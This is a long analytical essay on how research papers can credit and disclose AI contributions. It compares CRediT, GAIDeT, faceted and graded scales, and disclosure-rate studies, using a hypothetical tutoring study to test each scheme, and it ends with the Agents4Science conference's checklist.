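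Under the ICMJE criteria, Ana and Ben must both answer for the regression. They agreed to ensure that any question about the work is properly answered, and "the AI did the regression" isn't a proper answer. The norms in *AI and authorship* make human authors solely accountable for anything an AI analysed or coded, and require them to verify the code and the statistical claims. Under the March 2026 recommendations, Ben would answer for his check, and whoever had taken responsibility for the whole paper would answer for the rest. Under Levy's third option, each author would answer only for their own contribution, so Ben could be asked why he hadn't noticed the zeros, but nobody would have to defend the decision to use them. If journals stopped requiring authors to take responsibility, they would need a guarantor such as Schuklenk's.

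A researcher can be accountable for an error without being guilty of misconduct. American federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against researchers who acted recklessly, even if they intended no harm. Pennock and co-authors argue that using an AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. Ben did review the code, so his mistake looks more like negligence or bad luck. The three authors admit that institutions need clearer guidance on the difference.

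They also admit that their position is stricter than the one for human assistants. Universities don't usually hold the head of a project fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. If a human statistician had scored the absent pupils as zero, the statistician would have had to explain it and would have shared the embarrassment. With an AI in that role, the explanation and the embarrassment both fall entirely to Ana and Ben. They can ask the AI why it used zeros, and the answer may help them write the correction, but they will have to issue the correction themselves.

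## Contributor role lists extended to AI

Ana and Ben can answer for the whole tutoring paper and still tell readers which parts of it the AI did. Several groups have proposed vocabularies for doing this. Most of the proposals divide research into tasks, such as choosing a method or editing a text, and authors mark the ones in which an AI took part, rather than placing the AI's work on a single scale. Researchers already judge AI use partly by task. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90% accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions, while text generation was more contested.

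### An AI role in CRediT

The obvious place to record these tasks is CRediT, the list of 14 roles that many journals already print. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in the Dimensions database used it in 2024. Several submission systems have it built in. In an interview, *Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025), the Ukrainian professor Yana Suchikova presented a separate taxonomy for AI. A reader from IOP Publishing asked whether it could be an expansion of CRediT instead, which would make it much easier to implement.

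Journals could assign a new role called "AI assistance" to either a person or the AI system. In the first case, "Ben: AI assistance" would credit Ben for operating the AI. In the second, the AI would be listed as a contributor beside the people. It would get credit without becoming an author, because CRediT roles don't confer authorship.

A new role would let authors record work that no human did, which contributor statements now have no place for. But a single role for all AI assistance would cover both correcting a comma and choosing a regression, so it would need further detail to be of much use. Journals could avoid this by listing the AI under existing roles, such as formal analysis, but readers who are used to seeing authors in these statements might then mistake the AI for an author.

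CRediT's developers have argued for updating and extending its types of contribution, in a 2025 comment in *Nature* by Liz Allen, Veronique Kiermer and two colleagues. Allen and Kiermer also wrote a paper with Hosseini and two others, and all five belong to the committee that governs CRediT. The paper lists the growing use of AI among the changes in research since CRediT came out in 2015. The five accept that the roles need an update, but they think the suggestions so far are too varied for any one list to satisfy everybody, and that many extra roles would make CRediT harder to use across disciplines. Citing the *Nature* comment, they add that a revision would take coordination and resources that are not available. CRediT was therefore still at version 1.0 in March 2026, with no role for AI.

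### The tutoring paper under CRediT

The committee has published example tasks for each role. If Ana and Ben follow them and list only human names, their statement is short:

> Ana: conceptualization, investigation, writing – review and editing. Ben: software, validation, writing – review and editing.

Ana posed the question and collected the data. Ben gets two roles for his check because the committee's examples list debugging under software and replication under validation. Both edited the draft.

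Nobody appears under methodology, formal analysis or writing – original draft. The examples for those roles include choosing analysis techniques, performing statistical tests and creating the first full version of an article, all of which the AI did. A sharp reader might notice that the paper contains a regression but credits nobody with running it or with drafting the text. However, a paper doesn't have to fill all 14 roles, so readers could easily mistake the gap for an oversight.

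Ana could also list herself under formal analysis, but the statement would then conceal the AI's part completely and credit her with a decision she didn't make. She might argue that she used the AI and answers for the result, and that one of the committee's examples for the role is applying AI models to predict outcomes. But that example describes a researcher who uses a model as a method, whereas Ana's AI chose the method.

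CRediT has a validation role that gives people credit for checking an AI's work, but no role for directing an AI. Supervision comes closest, though the committee's examples concern overseeing and training team members.

### GAIDeT

Suchikova presented the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT). She and Natalia Tsybuliak had read an article by Jaime Teixeira da Silva and Serhii Nazarovets about papers that listed ChatGPT as an author, and published a reply calling for a taxonomy of contributions instead. The four then wrote one together. The word "delegation" is meant to stress that a human hands over the task and remains responsible for it.

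Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), in *GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, divide research into seven domains:

- conceptualization
- literature review
- methodology
- data analysis
- writing
- supervision
- ethical review

Each domain contains narrower tasks. Methodology, for example, includes designing the research and selecting methods. The online *GAIDeT Declaration Generator* has eight headings, because it replaces data analysis with a broader heading for data management and adds one for software development and automation. Authors enter their names and the AI's version, tick the tasks they delegated, and can add a comment. The generator then produces a paragraph to paste into the paper.

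Suchikova prefers listing tasks to naming tools, because tools change, and to providing full records of prompts, because there may be hundreds of prompts, some containing unpublished data. Even a complete record wouldn't let anyone reproduce an output without the same version of the system and the same settings.

For the tutoring paper, the declaration would read roughly as follows:

> In this study, Ana and Ben delegated these tasks from the GAIDeT taxonomy to generative AI ([tool and version]), with full human oversight: idea generation, selection of research methods, code generation, data analysis, and text generation. They are responsible for the final manuscript. The AI is not an author and bears no responsibility for the results.

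Readers learn far more about the regression from this than from the CRediT statement. They learn that the AI chose the method as well as running the analysis, so a reviewer who knows statistics can see what to check. They also learn that the AI generated text, but not whether it wrote one paragraph or a 6,000-word draft, or that Ana and Ben cut 2,400 of its words. They don't learn about Ben's check or the error he found.

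The phrase "full human oversight" is a weakness of the standard declaration because it assigns one degree of oversight to every task, whereas Suchikova and colleagues designed the taxonomy to specify the degree that each task requires. The CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, a version of the generator for the City University of New York's Graduate Center, states that all the tasks a user ticks took place under full human supervision. That description is fair for the draft, assuming that Ana and Ben read what they kept, but doubtful for the regression, since Ben only reran the code.

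The optional comment can fix some of this. Ana could write that Ben reran the code and corrected one error, and that 3,600 words of the AI's draft remain. *SMARTHEP* (2026), a paper about training PhD students in physics, includes a useful comment. Its GAIDeT declaration lists proofreading and editing, summarising, and adjusting tone. In the comment, the authors explain that they used a version of Gemini 3 trained on their own writing to unify the style of many contributors, and that they all reviewed and edited the result.

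A GAIDeT statement discloses AI use but gives the AI no credit, and it credits humans for directing or checking the AI only through the stock phrase about oversight. Suchikova would like journals to print it next to the CRediT statement. For the tutoring paper, only the two statements together would show both that an AI chose and ran the regression and that Ben validated it.

She also expects neutral names for tasks to make disclosure less embarrassing, but the evidence is not encouraging. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants had less trust in the researchers who used the language model and expected less accurate work from them, even though they knew exactly which task the model had done. They heard nothing about how anyone had checked the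 output. Editors might have reacted differently from these lay participants, but the result is a reason to mention Ben's check in the declaration.

### Six facets of a text

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) describes how a text was produced rather than the stages of research. Authors can rate a whole document, a section or a single paragraph on separate facets. The core model's facets are form, generation and evaluation, and an extended model adds intent, control and traceability.

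| Facet | Levels, starting from 0 |
|---|---|
| Form: changes to an existing text | None; spelling; grammar; local style; overall structure |
| Generation: how the text arose | Human writing; AI completion; simple prompt; detailed prompt; long conversation; designed multi-step process |
| Evaluation: who reviewed it | Nobody; software only; a human in part; a human in full; several stages or independent reviewers |
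| Intent: what the AI was for | None or unspecified; correcting language; transforming text; new text; ideas and argument |
| Control: who directed the work | Human; AI within narrow limits; human guiding AI; mostly AI with human approval; largely autonomous AI |
| Traceability: what records exist | None; informal notes; prompts or excerpts; full logs and drafts; independently verifiable records |

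The facets separate things that GAIDeT combines. If Ana and Ben read the whole draft closely, its text would get E3 for full human review. It would probably get C2 for control, since cutting 40% of the words is more than the light editing Xexéo describes at C3. The passage presenting the AI's hypothesis would get I4 for ideas, even if Ana had rewritten every word.

The form facet is less clear because it records how much a text was transformed, but not whether a person or an AI transformed it. The code would be F4 whether the AI reorganised Ana's draft or Ana reorganised the AI's.

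Xexéo intends the ratings as disclosure, cites the AI as a tool and leaves the human author responsible. Even so, two of the facets record human directing and checking in more detail than a GAIDeT declaration does, but they don't name the person who did it, so Ben would get no individual credit.

### IBM's attribution toolkit

He, Houde and Weisz surveyed IBM employees about credit for AI and used the findings to design a toolkit with a questionnaire. Users state how much of the work the human and the AI each did, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit turns their answers into a short or long statement modelled on Creative Commons licences, the standard labels for how people may reuse a work. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* carries the label "AIA No AI v1.0", which means nobody used AI to write it.

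Of these schemes, the toolkit comes closest to giving the AI credit, because its statement divides the work between human and machine. The project's description, *aiattribution/aiattribution.github.io*, compares the statement to "a credit line or disclosure note", which leaves open whether it gives credit or only discloses AI use. The statement also lets the humans claim their share of the work and records the review, though more as accountability than as a contribution.

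Assigning the AI an overall share of the tutoring paper would be awkward. The AI wrote the draft and ran the analysis but collected none of the data, and there is no obvious way to weigh a regression against visits to schools. Weisz concedes that the statements won't capture every way of working with an AI.

### Amount, quality and understanding

Naming a role or task doesn't show how much of it somebody did. *The Contributor Role Taxonomy tool must serve to record extent of authorship* (2026), a letter replying to the comment in *Nature*, makes this complaint about how CRediT records human contributions. The problem is fairly easy to fix. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes a form on which authors rate the AI's support for each activity as none, low, medium or high and briefly note what it did and where. Ana could enter "high" for both analysis and drafting.

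Recording "none" is useful too, because an unticked box may mean only that the author didn't think about it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) includes an example in which authors volunteered that they had not used language models to generate ideas, experiments or analyses. Ana could likewise state that she did not use them for data collection.

None of these forms shows whether the AI did a task well, so a suitable regression and an unsuitable one get the same tick. GAIDeT's developers can reply that judging quality is the reviewers' job and that a declaration helps them do it. Their *GAIDeT*, in Leiden Madtrics, gives the example of a reviewer who knows that an AI analysed the data and can evaluate the paper accordingly.

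Mirończuk raises a deeper objection, that the name of a task doesn't show whether the authors understood the result. Suppose two researchers have an AI look for references. One reads every source on the list and searches elsewhere too. The other lets the AI's selection determine which studies count. Both would tick the same box, but only the second has delegated a judgement. Mirończuk calls this cognitive delegation and allows it provided the author retains "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution.

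This develops Levy's idea of local responsibility and identifies what both statements for the tutoring paper leave out. Ana or Ben should be able to explain why the regression suits the question, though they needn't be able to produce the analysis from scratch.

A longer form wouldn't solve this, since anyone can declare that they understood. Mirończuk proposes using the lists before the work starts, so that researchers know what they will need to check for each task, and testing their understanding by questioning them without an AI at hand. These proposals are sensible but, as Mirończuk acknowledges, untested.

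### Long conversations and long forms

Tasks that are easy to separate on a checklist are much harder to tell apart in a conversation. Ana might ask the AI to tidy a paragraph about the results. It suggests dropping a weak comparison, she asks why, and 20 messages later they have a different regression, so the editing has turned into analysis. She would also have to decide whether to tick GAIDeT's box for formulating conclusions, since a full draft presumably contained some.

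Suchikova argues against publishing prompts because work with an AI is iterative and depends on context. These features also make it harder to sort the work into tasks afterwards. The problem grows when one system handles everything from the idea to the manuscript, because an author could then tick nearly every box. Mirończuk points out that readers learn less from a list of stages in such cases.

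Some of the researchers who helped to design DAISY suggested recording AI use as it happens and summarising it later. One proposed comparing the record with the final manuscript and generating a draft declaration from it. This would help Ana, who could otherwise forget how the regression had changed. But it would also create a log of her work, and another participant wanted disclosure to remain a "trust space". A private log that she used only to write her own declaration would respect both wishes.

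More detailed scales take more effort to apply. Xexéo's six facets allow 18,750 combinations, and rating each paragraph of a 40-paragraph paper on all six would take 240 judgements. Xexéo warns that this could produce fatigue, inconsistency and false precision, and Xexéo's rating of the proposal itself is inconsistent. Xexéo wrote it in a long conversation with an AI and rates its traceability T2 in one place and T3 in another. The paper also gets E3, which requires a human to have reviewed the entire text, but the explanation mentions only a full review of its conceptual structure and main claims. Tired authors with a deadline will probably apply the scale even less consistently than its inventor did.

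Xexéo's remedy is to treat the three core facets as the minimum, let a community standard decide which others each type of document needs, and test whether different people give the same ratings. GAIDeT's remedy is a generator that takes a few minutes to use, but authors can easily paste a ready-made sentence about full oversight without thinking. Forms seem to help authors remember what to include, although a complete disclosure can still be inaccurate. According to Xexéo, the evaluation of DAISY showed that a structured form can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable.

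For now, missing declarations are a bigger problem than careless ones. Mirończuk cites an analysis by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. IBM Research reports that even IBM's own software developers were reluctant to tag code they had written with the company's AI assistant, and some felt that doing so would embarrass them in front of their peers. This evidence suggests that a short form would work better than a precise one, because people would be more likely to complete it.

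GAIDeT's developers say that it exists to help honest researchers and cannot guarantee verification. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* disputes the further claim that transparency about AI use makes that use responsible. The objection is sound, since a researcher could accurately declare a reckless use of AI, but readers still have to know about a use before they can criticise it.

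### Adoption by late 2026

Hundreds of journals, from publishers including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, use CRediT to describe people's contributions, and PLOS requires it in all its journals. Many publishers still collect the roles only as a sentence at the end of the paper, so databases can't easily search them, and the same would be true of an AI role.

Few journals are known to have adopted GAIDeT, and those are small. In September 2025, Suchikova named three Ukrainian journals that had begun pilots: the *Ukrainian Journal of Radiology and Oncology*, the *Kharkiv Dental Journal* and the *Karazin Journal of Immunology*. Nazarovets was then looking for volunteer journals to put the declarations into the records of Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers. Bioregistry's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy* shows that GAIDeT has since acquired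 permanent identifiers, which let software recognise its terms. Individual authors can also use GAIDeT on their own, as the physicists did, without waiting for a journal to adopt it.

IBM's toolkit remains a voluntary research prototype, and Xexéo presents the facets as a call to action, not a finished standard. Large publishers still mostly rely on prose declarations. The closest to a structured rule that Xexéo found is guidance from the engineering society IEEE, which requires authors to name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its output and briefly explain the level of use.

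Suchikova suggested two signs that GAIDeT was working after a journal had used it for a year: at least 80% of submissions would include a valid declaration, and editors would less often have to ask what exactly the AI did. A journal could see both signs even if many of the declarations were wrong.

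## Scales that give AI more recognition as its role grows

Several proposals grade the AI's role in a paper on a single scale, from slight to very large. Each higher grade brings the AI more recognition or the paper more scrutiny. An editor with many submissions may prefer a single grade to a list of tasks or a set of six facets.

### From tool to autonomous discoverer

In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Caparelli Piochi criticises journals and conferences for treating AI use as a single checkbox, so that checking grammar and generating hypotheses trigger the same requirement. This criticism no longer quite applies to Springer Nature, whose colours separate the two uses. But Caparelli Piochi's four levels also give the AI more recognition as its role grows.

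| Level | Autonomy | Intellectual contribution | Example | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | None; humans direct everything | Carries out specified computations | AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| 2. Assistant | Low; suggests options and a human decides | Curates, filters or generates candidates | A language model used for brainstorming | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
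| 3. Collaborator | Medium; a human validates its work | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments | AI co-scientists, which propose and refine hypotheses | Structured AI contribution statement |
| 4. Autonomous discoverer | High; does research independently from start to finish | Originates the core findings | Autonomous laboratories | Mandatory AI contributor section and a human accountability statement |

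Caparelli Piochi calls the step from assistant to collaborator "the consequential one". An assistant offers options and the researchers choose among them, so they still make the intellectual decisions. When the AI is a collaborator, it supplies the ideas and the design, and the researchers check them. Disclosure also changes at this step, from a line in the acknowledgements to a separate section of the paper.

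In practice, it is hard to tell an assistant from a collaborator. If an AI lists ten hypotheses and Ana tests the one she likes best, the AI is an assistant because Ana decided among options, but it is also a collaborator because it generated the hypothesis and she validated it. The levels would need a rule about how much choosing counts as deciding.

The scale also assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and opacity of reasoning increase together, but its own example of a tool, AlphaFold, suggests otherwise. AlphaFold has no autonomy on this scale, yet nobody can follow its reasoning from a protein's sequence to its shape as they could follow a textbook derivation. Conversely, the AI in the tutoring example chose its regression with little direction, and any statistician can read the result.

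The top level has a similar problem. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes a self-driving laboratory, which selects and runs experiments within a defined domain, from an "AI Scientist", which also forms and revises hypotheses. A self-driving laboratory that spends a month optimising one chemical reaction may be highly autonomous without originating anything a chemist would call a core finding.

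### Five recommendations

Caparelli Piochi addresses the recommendations to different bodies:

1. Journals and conferences should classify AI use by level instead of asking whether authors used it.
2. Leading journals and conferences should require an AI contribution statement at levels 3 and 4. It would identify the system and describe its role, how humans validated the work, and any known limitations.
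3. At the same two levels, named people should take responsibility for specific aspects of the work.
4. Funders should give researchers credit for building scientific AI systems, as they do for building experimental apparatus.
5. Publishers, conferences, funders and bodies such as COPE and the ICMJE should form a working group to agree on common standards.

The human accountability statement, the third of these, adds to current practice by naming who is accountable for each part of a paper. Under the ICMJE criteria, every author already agrees to be accountable for the whole paper, but readers don't learn whom to ask about the regression, for example. A statement for the tutoring paper might name Ben for the code and Ana for the choice of model. Agreeing on the statement before publication could also be useful, because Ana might realize that she isn't willing to sign for that choice.

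A general sentence accepting responsibility is much less informative. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* includes a survey of 109 computer scientists, 71% of whom expected a disclosure to contain such a sentence. Only 23% of disclosures in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, contained one, as did 2% of disclosures in papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. The same statement accepting full responsibility appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Copying would be harder if the statement had to name the person responsible for each analysis.

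The scale grades AI contributions, but no level qualifies an AI as an author, not even autonomous discoverer. Caparelli Piochi bases this on the accountability objection and adds that an AI cannot testify in a misconduct investigation. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026) cites large physics collaborations and the norms for crediting software as precedents.

### Four types of involvement

A shorter proposal came a year earlier, in a letter to a journal on medical simulation. Nosratzehi, Nosratzehi and Keikha (2025), in *Beyond recommendations*, agree that an AI should not be an author, but think that the phrase "substantial contribution" has become hard to apply to systems that can criticise methods and generate hypotheses. They propose four types of involvement:

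- Type I is mechanical assistance, such as correcting grammar.
- Type II is improvement of style and language.
- Type III is suggesting or synthesising content, such as summarising the literature.
- Type IV is a conceptual or analytical contribution, such as proposing a framework or a critique.

Each type in the letter's scheme carries its own disclosure obligations, and types III and IV also require editorial oversight or annotation by reviewers. The important distinction is between form and content, which IBM's employees also saw as very different. This threshold is lower than the one in Caparelli Piochi's four-level scale, where an AI that filters the literature for a researcher is only an assistant. Under the letter's scheme, an AI summary of the same literature would require editorial oversight.

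The letter grades AI contributions by how much scrutiny they need, not how much recognition they deserve, so a type IV contribution earns the AI no recognition. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, likewise separates disclosures by risk. That may be enough for an editor deciding which papers to check, but it is less useful to a hiring committee that wants to know what Ana did.

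### One number for the tutoring paper

The tutoring paper falls between levels 2 and 3 on Caparelli Piochi's scale. Ana set the question, and the AI proposed one of the three hypotheses. The AI also chose the regression, which goes beyond running specified computations as a tool would and looks like part of a collaborator's design work, although the AI didn't design any data collection.

The draft barely counts, because the levels describe discovery and not writing. That omission matters for real papers too. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026), a study of economics working papers with one human author, states that Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, while other models edited it and helped with code. A reader would learn more from that statement than from any of the four levels. The tutoring paper is easier to classify with Nosratzehi and colleagues' types. The draft is at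 least type III, and the hypothesis and regression are both type IV.

A journal that wanted one grade would need a rule for combining these parts. Taking the highest level would make the paper a level 3, the same as one in which an AI had generated every hypothesis and designed every experiment. Averaging would be worse. If Ana gives the question and the data collection 0 for no AI, the hypothesis and the regression 3 each, and the draft 2, the average is 1.6. That falls between tool and assistant, which doesn't describe anything the AI did. The levels are also only ranks, like the scores in the IBM survey, so their average has no clear meaning.

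Other proposals keep the grades but apply them to smaller units. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted research in information theory, recommends describing separate components, such as a lemma or a counterexample, wherever authors can identify them. "Human-proved" and "AI-proved" are poor labels for a whole proof, because a proof that is almost entirely the work of a human or an AI may depend on a single lemma or correction from the other.

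*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) applies the idea to CRediT. Its proposal, CRediT-AIR, elaborates on a suggestion by ChatGPT. For each role, it reports the extent and autonomy of AI involvement alongside the human contributions. This formally recognises the AI's contribution without making the AI an author. For the tutoring paper, it could show heavy AI involvement in formal analysis, a little in conceptualization and none in investigation. Researchers could also use such records from many papers to study whether AI replaces human co-authors in particular tasks.

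A single number can still serve as a warning, because a paper whose highest level is 3 has at least one part that needs a closer look. But the number can't show that the AI did much of the analysis and little of the design, and a committee shouldn't use it to divide the credit.

### How much AI use goes undeclared

Caparelli Piochi argues for a scale partly on evidence that the present rules don't work. The position paper compares five studies, but only two include a disclosure rate. The larger, an analysis of 950,000 papers from 2023 and 2024, put AI use at 9–16% and disclosure below 3%.

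More recent estimates of use are higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports its main finding in its title and lists an earlier estimate of 23% for computer science abstracts in September 2024. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* uses a sudden rise in words that language models favour to calculate that at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to the PubMed database in 2024 were processed with such a model.

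The disclosure rate varies greatly depending on which papers are examined. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) report a rate of 0.1% for papers since 2023. For early 2025, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it. AI use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without. However, their full texts came disproportionately from open-access publishers.

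Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including some from subscription journals. The share disclosing AI help with the writing rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025. That year it was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, and 2.2% or less at the other publishers Cokyasar lists. *Lexical Diffusion* found a similar share, 4.4%, among 633 ophthalmology articles published between January 2024 and May 2026.

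Disclosure rates are far higher in some other places. According to Fourie, about one in five economics working papers disclosed AI use between July and October 2026. At the two computer science conferences, 64% of ICLR submissions and 40% of accepted EMNLP papers did. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI, and EMNLP had a checklist. These fields differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that many authors disclose AI use when they are given a place to do it.

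In July 2022, Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to publish postcards from an imaginary trip to New York, with varying amounts of help from GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023). Participants tended to think that the AI-assisted postcards belonged to the AI. Yet only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI when they filled in a blank author field, whether they had edited its text, chosen among three versions or accepted the one they were given.

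In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people a list of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 of them selected it. When the supposed ghostwriter was a person called Sasha, 79 named a human helper. This second experiment also differed from the first in other ways, so the list may not explain the whole increase in people crediting the AI. The researchers concluded that a more continuous form of declaration might suit writers better than a label.

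Nobody knows the size of the gap, because the tools for finding undeclared AI text miss much of it. In one medical journal, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) classified 11.2% of articles as containing AI text by March 2025, but the detector flagged only 40% of the papers that reported using a language model. Fourie's detector flagged about one in seven of the economics papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed any. Four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could assess concerned code, data, analysis and similar work, which leaves no trace in the prose. A detector would also miss the hypothesis and the regression in the tutoring paper, the two contributions that a graded scale would rank highest.

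*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites *Nature*'s 2025 survey, in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to. In journalism, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 200 articles that a detector had flagged and found no disclosure by the author in 96.5% of them.

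This is good evidence that researchers don't disclose their AI use, but weaker evidence for Caparelli Piochi's claim that they hide it to take full credit. In *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, 75 of 110 researchers who used AI had not disclosed it. Of those 75, 60% said the use had seemed too minor and 16% worried about how others would see it. People may not admit to wanting undeserved credit, but if most of them are telling the truth, clearer disclosure instructions would help more than a new form of recognition.

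### The temptation to report a lower level

A scale lets authors understate AI's role without hiding it entirely, by disclosing at level 2 what they ought to disclose at level 3. Ana could describe the hypothesis as the product of brainstorming. She would then need only an acknowledgement, instead of a contribution statement and a signed acceptance of responsibility, and readers would give her more of the credit for the idea. Under Nosratzehi and colleagues' scheme, reporting a type III use as type II would also let her avoid the editor's extra attention.

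Earp and colleagues predict that some otherwise honest researchers will skip disclosure when it takes a lot of work. The same reasoning applies to each step of a scale. Caparelli Piochi hopes that giving the AI positive credit will reduce concealment, but the AI's credit doesn't benefit Ana and may reduce her own.

Authors already seem to prefer reporting the milder uses. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that around 80% of disclosures in one small sample mentioned proofreading or editing and only 3.5% mentioned generating text, a very different ratio from the one in surveys. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosures mentioned editing the paper. Editing is also very common, however, so these figures don't prove that anyone understated their use. Most of the economists, by contrast, reported work on code or data, perhaps because their profession has long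 thanked research assistants for it.

A journal could reduce the temptation by asking for facts instead of a level. "Who proposed each hypothesis?" leaves less room for a flattering answer than "Was the AI an assistant or a collaborator?" The journal could also require an accountability statement at every level, so that choosing a lower level wouldn't save any work. To decide what to ask, it could start with the survey of computer scientists. Respondents thought disclosure was most necessary for tasks such as generating synthetic data and proposing hypotheses, and less necessary for writing code or drafting text. The study therefore suggests requiring disclosure for the first group and recommending it for the second. For all tasks, respondents wanted disclosure more when humans had been less involved.

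### A prize-worthy discovery by an AI

Caparelli Piochi tests the scale on two hard cases. In one, an autonomous system generates a hypothesis that, once validated by researchers, solves a major open problem. The humans would be the authors, and a mandatory section would document the AI's part. The paper compares this to awarding a prize to the scientists who built a telescope or detector rather than to the instrument.

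The case is plausible. The Nobel Turing Challenge aims to develop AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and King thinks progress is ahead of schedule. But the telescope is a poor comparison for an autonomous discoverer because it doesn't propose what to look for. King describes Adam, a robot system for research on yeast genes that weighed competing hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its probabilities based on the results. An instrument that did all this would be a level 4 contributor, but under the telescope comparison, it would count as a level 1 tool.

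Under this comparison, credit may also go to the wrong people. The scientists who win a prize for a detector designed and built it, so their counterparts are the AI's developers, not a biologist who subscribes to a company's system and gives it a problem. The biologist may deserve authorship if she recognised the answer as important and tested it thoroughly, but not a prize for thinking of it. Caparelli Piochi's fourth recommendation would give the developers some credit, but only when they apply for grants.

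A byline and a prize also serve different purposes. Somebody has to answer for a paper, which is a practical reason to put the biologist's name on it even if the AI had the idea. A prize committee doesn't need someone to answer for the work, so it can honour the developers, reward the validation or give no prize that year.

### A finding that nobody can explain

In the other hard case, the researchers can't explain how the AI reached its conclusion. Caparelli Piochi would hold them accountable for the validation protocol, the set of tests they design and carry out, rather than for the model's internal reasoning. They would answer for the rigour of the tests, for admitting the tests' limits and for deciding to publish despite the remaining uncertainty.

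This works well for testable claims. If an AI predicts that a molecule will kill a bacterium, a laboratory can test it, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone thought of the molecule. Scientists have always been free to get hypotheses from dreams and lucky guesses. Requiring them to explain an AI's reasoning would set a higher standard than they meet for their own hunches.

The protocol has to account for how many ideas the AI tried. Suppose it searches the data for 200 patterns, none of them real. A test that passes 5% of false patterns will let through about ten. If the authors test those ten again on new data, an average of 0.5 will pass. Authors who report only the successful test would be hiding the most important weakness, and they may not know about it unless the AI kept a record of its failures.

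Validation is also harder when the reasoning is the contribution. A mathematician can't validate a proof by trying it on a few examples, because every step the result depends on needs checking. *From Formulation to Articulation* therefore withholds its grade for analytical verification from a complete theorem if a human proof relies on an unchecked AI lemma.

The tutoring regression falls between the molecule and the proof. Ben's rerun is a kind of validation protocol, but it tests only whether the code gives the same answer twice. He and Ana could test the regression better by inventing data for 400 pupils in which tutoring raises scores by exactly five points, then checking whether the AI's regression recovers that effect. They wouldn't need to know why the AI chose that regression.

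However, they would need to know what could go wrong. The invented data will expose a regression that wrongly ignores earlier test scores only if Ana and Ben think to give the weakest pupils in it the most tutoring. Under the validation reply, authors therefore do not need to understand the AI's reasoning, but they still need to understand their subject. This is a weaker form of Mirończuk's requirement that authors be able to justify and defend their claims, and authors who also let the AI design the tests would not meet even that.

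## Agents4Science, the conference that required AI first authors

The Agents4Science checklist is one of the few proposals for grading AI contributions that have had a large trial. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference, on 22 October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI as its first author, and authors had to complete the checklist for every paper they submitted.

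The organisers thought the ban on AI authors gave researchers a reason to hide or play down what an AI had done. They billed Agents4Science as the first venue where AI authorship was "not only allowed but required", and as a low-risk place to start developing norms for attribution.

### The first-author rule

In many sciences, the first author is the person who did most of the work. Agents4Science reserved that position for an AI agent, a language-model system that can use tools and carry out many steps by itself. Humans could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the AI had to do the core work, including the coding, figures and writing. The organisers did not want research done mainly by people, or papers that relied heavily on their human authors' laboratory experiments. The tutoring paper might have been ineligible for a similar reason, since Ana collected all the data.

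This rule was only about contribution. An AI did not have to approve the paper or agree to be accountable for it, so the conference in effect dropped the third and fourth ICMJE criteria for AI authors.

All 48 accepted papers had an AI model as first author, as Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. About three-quarters named a single model, and the rest named several. But most entries on the Agents4Science web page of accepted papers give only the human names. The few exceptions list authors such as "AI Agent" and "Endocrine Agents".

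### Four stages and four bands

The checklist divides research into four stages:

- Hypothesis development covers the background research, the choice of question and who proposed the idea.
- Experimental design and implementation covers designing the experiments, writing the code and running it.
- Analysis covers processing the data and interpreting the results.
- Writing covers the text, the figures, the layout and the way the paper tells its story.

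For each stage, authors chose one of four bands and explained their choice.

| Band | Human contribution | AI contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least 95% | At most 5% |
| B | 50–95% | 5–50% |
| C | 5–50% | 50–95% |
| D | At most 5% | At least 95% |

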